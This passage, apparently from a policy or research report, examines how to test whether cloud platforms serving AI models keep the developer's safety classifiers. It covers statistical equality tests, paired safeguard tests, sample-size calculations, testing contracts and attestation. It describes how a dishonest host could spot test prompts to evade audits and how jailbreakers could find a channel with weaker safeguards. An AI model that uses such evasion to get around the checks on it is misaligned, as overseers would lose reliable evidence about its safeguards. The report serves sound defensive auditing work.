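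Filters can also make a model look less capable than it is. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a set of puzzles hidden in stories, a filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 that got through. A researcher who counted the blocks as wrong answers would rate Fable 5.1 as very poor at these puzzles, while another researcher might rate it highly after testing it through a channel with a looser classifier.

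There is direct evidence of a host adding a filter, but from a smaller service. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to various hosts. The service rejected 123 of the paper's prompts about malicious code and other harms. Harmless prompts sent with the same credentials went through, which made an outage or account problem unlikely. The paper concludes that the host filtered the prompts before they reached the model.

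### Testing whether two channels serve the same model

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test of whether an API serves the advertised model. The tester sends about 25 prompts to both the API and a trusted copy of the model, and collects around ten replies per prompt from each. Models choose words partly at random, so the test compares the two sets of replies as a whole rather than checking whether individual replies match.

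The tester then lines up pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. This produces three averages, one for pairs from the trusted copy, one for pairs from the API, and one for pairs with a reply from each. The test statistic estimates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = similarity within trusted copy + similarity within API − 2 × similarity between them

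For example, if replies matched at 40% of positions within each collection but at only 28% between the two, the statistic would be 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.24. If the API served the same model, replies would also match at about 40% of positions between the collections, and the statistic would be close to zero.

Chance alone can push the statistic above zero. To allow for this, the tester shuffles the replies between the two collections many times and recalculates the statistic each time. If the original value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the API's replies come from a different distribution than the other collection's.

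In simulations, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as lower numerical precision or a hidden watermark. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial APIs for Meta's open-weight Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 each, and it flagged 11 of them.

Outsiders have no trusted copy of Claude or GPT, so they would have to use the developer's own API as the reference. The test could then show that Bedrock and Anthropic's API differ, but not which one has departed from the model Anthropic evaluated.

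A difference doesn't necessarily mean weaker safeguards either. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that running the same weights on different serving software can change benchmark accuracy by several percentage points. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed a later test to allow for the many legitimate ways of serving a model. It kept false alarms within the accepted limit on all 26 honest endpoints and could detect, with a few hundred requests, a host that sent 10% of requests to a different model. The tester needs a local copy of the model to score the replies, so the method suits open-weight models better than Claude or GPT.

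*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for how many queries a tester needs to catch a host that swaps models on some requests:

m = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

Here ε is the share of requests sent to the substitute, q is the chance that a reply from the substitute is recognisable as such, and δ is the acceptable risk of missing the substitution. If a host swapped the model on 10% of requests and half of those replies were recognisable, a tester who accepted a 5% risk would need ln(20) / (0.1 × 0.5), or about 60 queries.

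A dishonest host could recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns. The big clouds have less reason to cheat, but they could single out test prompts in the same way if a parity test relied on a published list.

Even a perfect test of whether two channels serve the same model wouldn't show that they have the same classifiers. If a cloud ran Fable 5's exact weights without the biology classifier, an important safeguard against weapons, it would still pass a test based on continuing paragraphs from Wikipedia, the task Gao and colleagues used in their experiments. The classifier wouldn't have blocked any of those prompts, so the cloud would produce the same kind of text as Anthropic's API.

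This kind of test is more useful when it includes harmful prompts. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to unofficial resellers of AI models, using some standard sets of harmful prompts. According to the paper, a pass doesn't certify that a reseller is serving the model faithfully, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. If a reseller fails, the tester still has to find out whether the model, a classifier or another filter caused the difference.

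### A paired test of safeguards

A better test of parity would send the same prompts to both channels and record which layer, if any, stopped each one. The prompts have to trigger the safeguards without asking for anything dangerous. Antivirus companies have a similar problem, and they have agreed on a harmless file that all their scanners treat as a virus. A developer could likewise publish a phrase that its classifiers always block, which would let anyone check in a minute whether a classifier was running on a particular cloud.

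The phrase wouldn't reveal whether the cloud was using an old version or a looser threshold. To check for those, the tester needs several hundred harmless questions that the classifier usually blocks, including some close to the threshold. Anthropic could supply many of these from the legitimate biology questions that its classifiers catch. The tester should also include similar questions that the classifier ought to allow, so that a channel doesn't look good just because it blocks everything. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety test for AI agents in business settings, similarly pairs suspicious tasks with closely matched benign ones.

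The tester should use the same snapshot name, system prompt, sampling settings and maximum reply length on both channels. They should use ordinary accounts without exemptions, turn off fallback, and set adjustable filters as similarly as possible. Regions are harder to match because developers' own APIs offer less choice. According to Ansari, Anthropic's API let customers choose only between US and global processing in May 2026, so a fair comparison would use the US option and a US region on Bedrock. The tester should send each prompt to both channels at most a few minutes apart, in case an operator updates a classifier during the test.

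One attempt per prompt may not be enough for a parity test. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), a filter run by the Chinese developer Moonshot let a prompt through twice, then blocked it ten times in a row. The researchers wanted to find the text that triggered the filter, so they counted a prompt as blocked after one block but as passing only after three passes in a row. In a parity test, that rule would hide occasional blocks and misses. A better test would send every prompt the same number of times on both channels and report how often it gets through on each.

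The test could also change the safeguards it measures. An account that sends hundreds of prompts about viruses looks like an attacker's. OpenAI can switch high-risk accounts to stricter refusals, and any operator might suspend the account halfway through. Operators could promise not to penalise the test, and the tester could wait until afterwards to tell them which accounts it used. The tester could also spread the prompts over several accounts, if the operators allow it.

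The tester then has to assign each result to a layer. The table uses block messages recorded by *DEPUTYBENCH* and the companies' documented responses:

| Result | Typical sign |
|---|---|
| Account check | An error about permissions or data retention |
| Developer classifier | On Anthropic's API, the stop reason "refusal" with a category; on OpenAI's, an error about possible cybersecurity risk; on Google's, a fixed reply about "Gemini's filters" |
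| Cloud filter | On Azure, the code "content_filter" |
| Model refusal | Ordinary text that declines and gives no useful help |
| Answer | Text that gives the requested help, even if it begins with a refusal |
| Technical failure | A timeout or outage, after which the tester tries again |

These signs may differ between clouds. If OpenAI's classifier blocks a reply on Azure, for instance, Microsoft might return a different error. The tester may sometimes have to record a block without knowing which company's system caused it.

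Blocks outside the model are common enough to affect test results. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) tested models through OpenRouter and found that 9.5% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 produced either a safety flag or no text from the model, compared with 3.0% for versions of Claude Opus 4.6.

*BioDisclose* (2026), a test of biology safeguards, measures the whole system in its main analysis, so it treats a blocked request as revealing nothing. It then repeats the analysis without the blocked requests to see how the model itself behaves.

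A parity test needs to record classifier blocks and model refusals separately. Suppose a tester sends 600 prompts to each channel. On the developer's API, the classifier blocks 500 and the model refuses 88 of the rest. On the cloud, no classifier acts and the model refuses 588. Both channels stop 98% of the prompts, but someone with a jailbreak that defeats the model's training would still face a classifier on the developer's API but not on the cloud.

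### How many prompts would it take?

Suppose that the developer's API blocks 98% of the test prompts and the cloud blocks 95%. A tester might accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none and want an 80% chance of detecting this one. In the standard formula, these choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84. If the channels receive separate, independent samples, each needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.95)² ≈ 585 prompts.

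The tester would then expect about 12 misses on the developer's API and 29 on the cloud platform. Smaller gaps take many more prompts. Telling 98% from 97% would take about 3,800 per channel.

Sending the same prompts to both channels can reduce the number of prompts needed. The tester can then use McNemar's test, which compares the number of prompts blocked only by the cloud platform with the number blocked only by the developer's API. If the cloud platform missed everything the developer's API missed, plus another 3% of the prompts, about 260 prompts would be enough. If the misses on the two channels were unrelated, the tester would need about 590, so using the same prompts wouldn't reduce the number.

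Suzuki used this test for Claude Haiku 4.5. On four prompts, its verdict varied on Anthropic's API but not on Bedrock, and no prompt showed the reverse. If each of the four had been equally likely to vary on either channel, all four would have varied on the same one 12.5% of the time (2 × 0.5⁴), which is too often to rule out chance. With six prompts, that would happen only about 3% of the time.

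A test that finds no misses still leaves some uncertainty. If a channel blocks all 300 prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. With 70 prompts and no misses, the limit is 4.2%.

A test that finds no difference doesn't prove that the channels are equal, either. If both block 98% of 585 separate prompts, the true gap could still be about 1.6 percentage points in either direction. The tester should therefore decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, and should also allow for the number of comparisons. Testing four models on three clouds takes 12 comparisons. If these are independent, there is a 46% chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level.

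These calculations apply only to prompts like the ones in the test. Attackers look for unusual prompts that get through, and a channel that blocks every harmless trigger could still fail against a new jailbreak. To compare resistance to jailbreaks, authorised testers could spend the same amount of time attacking each channel, then try every successful jailbreak on the other. If nearly everything that worked on Anthropic's API also worked on Bedrock, but half of the jailbreaks found on Bedrock failed on Anthropic's API, Bedrock would be the weaker channel.

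### Contracts that limit testing

Six of the nine developers in *Silent Updates* have terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it. Cohere bans benchmarking explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader rules against using their services to compete with them. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a rule in July 2025, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among its concerns.

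The count of six may overstate the problem for safety researchers. A rule about competitors doesn't clearly apply to a university, and researchers regularly publish tests of closed models, as Suzuki and Mittal did. Testers who deliberately trigger weapons classifiers have more reason to worry about usage policies than about competitor rules, since operators can enforce those policies by closing the account. On a cloud platform, testers may have to satisfy both the cloud company's terms and the developer's.

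Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing in the public interest. Testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company within a set period. One objection is that a company that knows about a test in advance can prepare for it, but letting testers notify the company afterwards would address this. Another is that someone looking for jailbreaks could pose as a researcher. Limiting protection to harmless trigger prompts would reduce this risk, but attack tests would then still need the companies' permission.

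They also suggest that companies disclose changes to classifiers and system prompts within a fixed period. If each cloud published a log of these changes, customers could see which clouds were still waiting for an update. Attackers could see this too, so it would be safer to publish an entry only after every channel had the fix.

### Auditors and attestation

An auditor with access to the operators' systems could compare classifier versions, thresholds and installation dates, which outside testers can only infer. For Claude on Bedrock, both AWS and Anthropic would need to give the auditor access to their systems.

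Auditors may see only what a company chooses to show them, and settings can change after an audit ends. Auditors could guard against both problems by running a paired test from ordinary accounts at unannounced times. *Silent Updates* notes that companies may learn to do well on a fixed set of prompts without improving elsewhere, and suggests changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders use private ones.

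Cryptographic attestation could provide evidence while depending less on an auditor's access. The operator would run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that keeps other software out. The hardware hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash. If Anthropic published the approved hash for Fable 5 and its classifiers, a Bedrock customer could compare it with the signed hash from AWS's servers.

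Ansari considers this possible within two or three years, because Google Cloud, AWS and Nvidia already sell much of the underlying technology. However, none of the four services in that survey (Anthropic's API, OpenAI's API, Vertex AI and Bedrock) offered such proof to API customers. Ansari estimates that zero-knowledge proofs, which could show that a particular model produced a reply without revealing the model's weights, need another five to ten years of research.

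Attestation would have to cover the classifiers, since a hash of the model alone would match even if the operator had left them out. The customer would also need proof for each reply, because otherwise the operator could send some requests to an unprotected server. Since Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip with different software, it would have to keep a list of approved hashes and update it after every change. A company might reasonably worry that this would delay urgent fixes.

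Matching hashes would be strong evidence that two channels use the same components and settings, but they wouldn't show how well those components work. An approved classifier that misses a jailbreak on one channel will probably miss it on the other.
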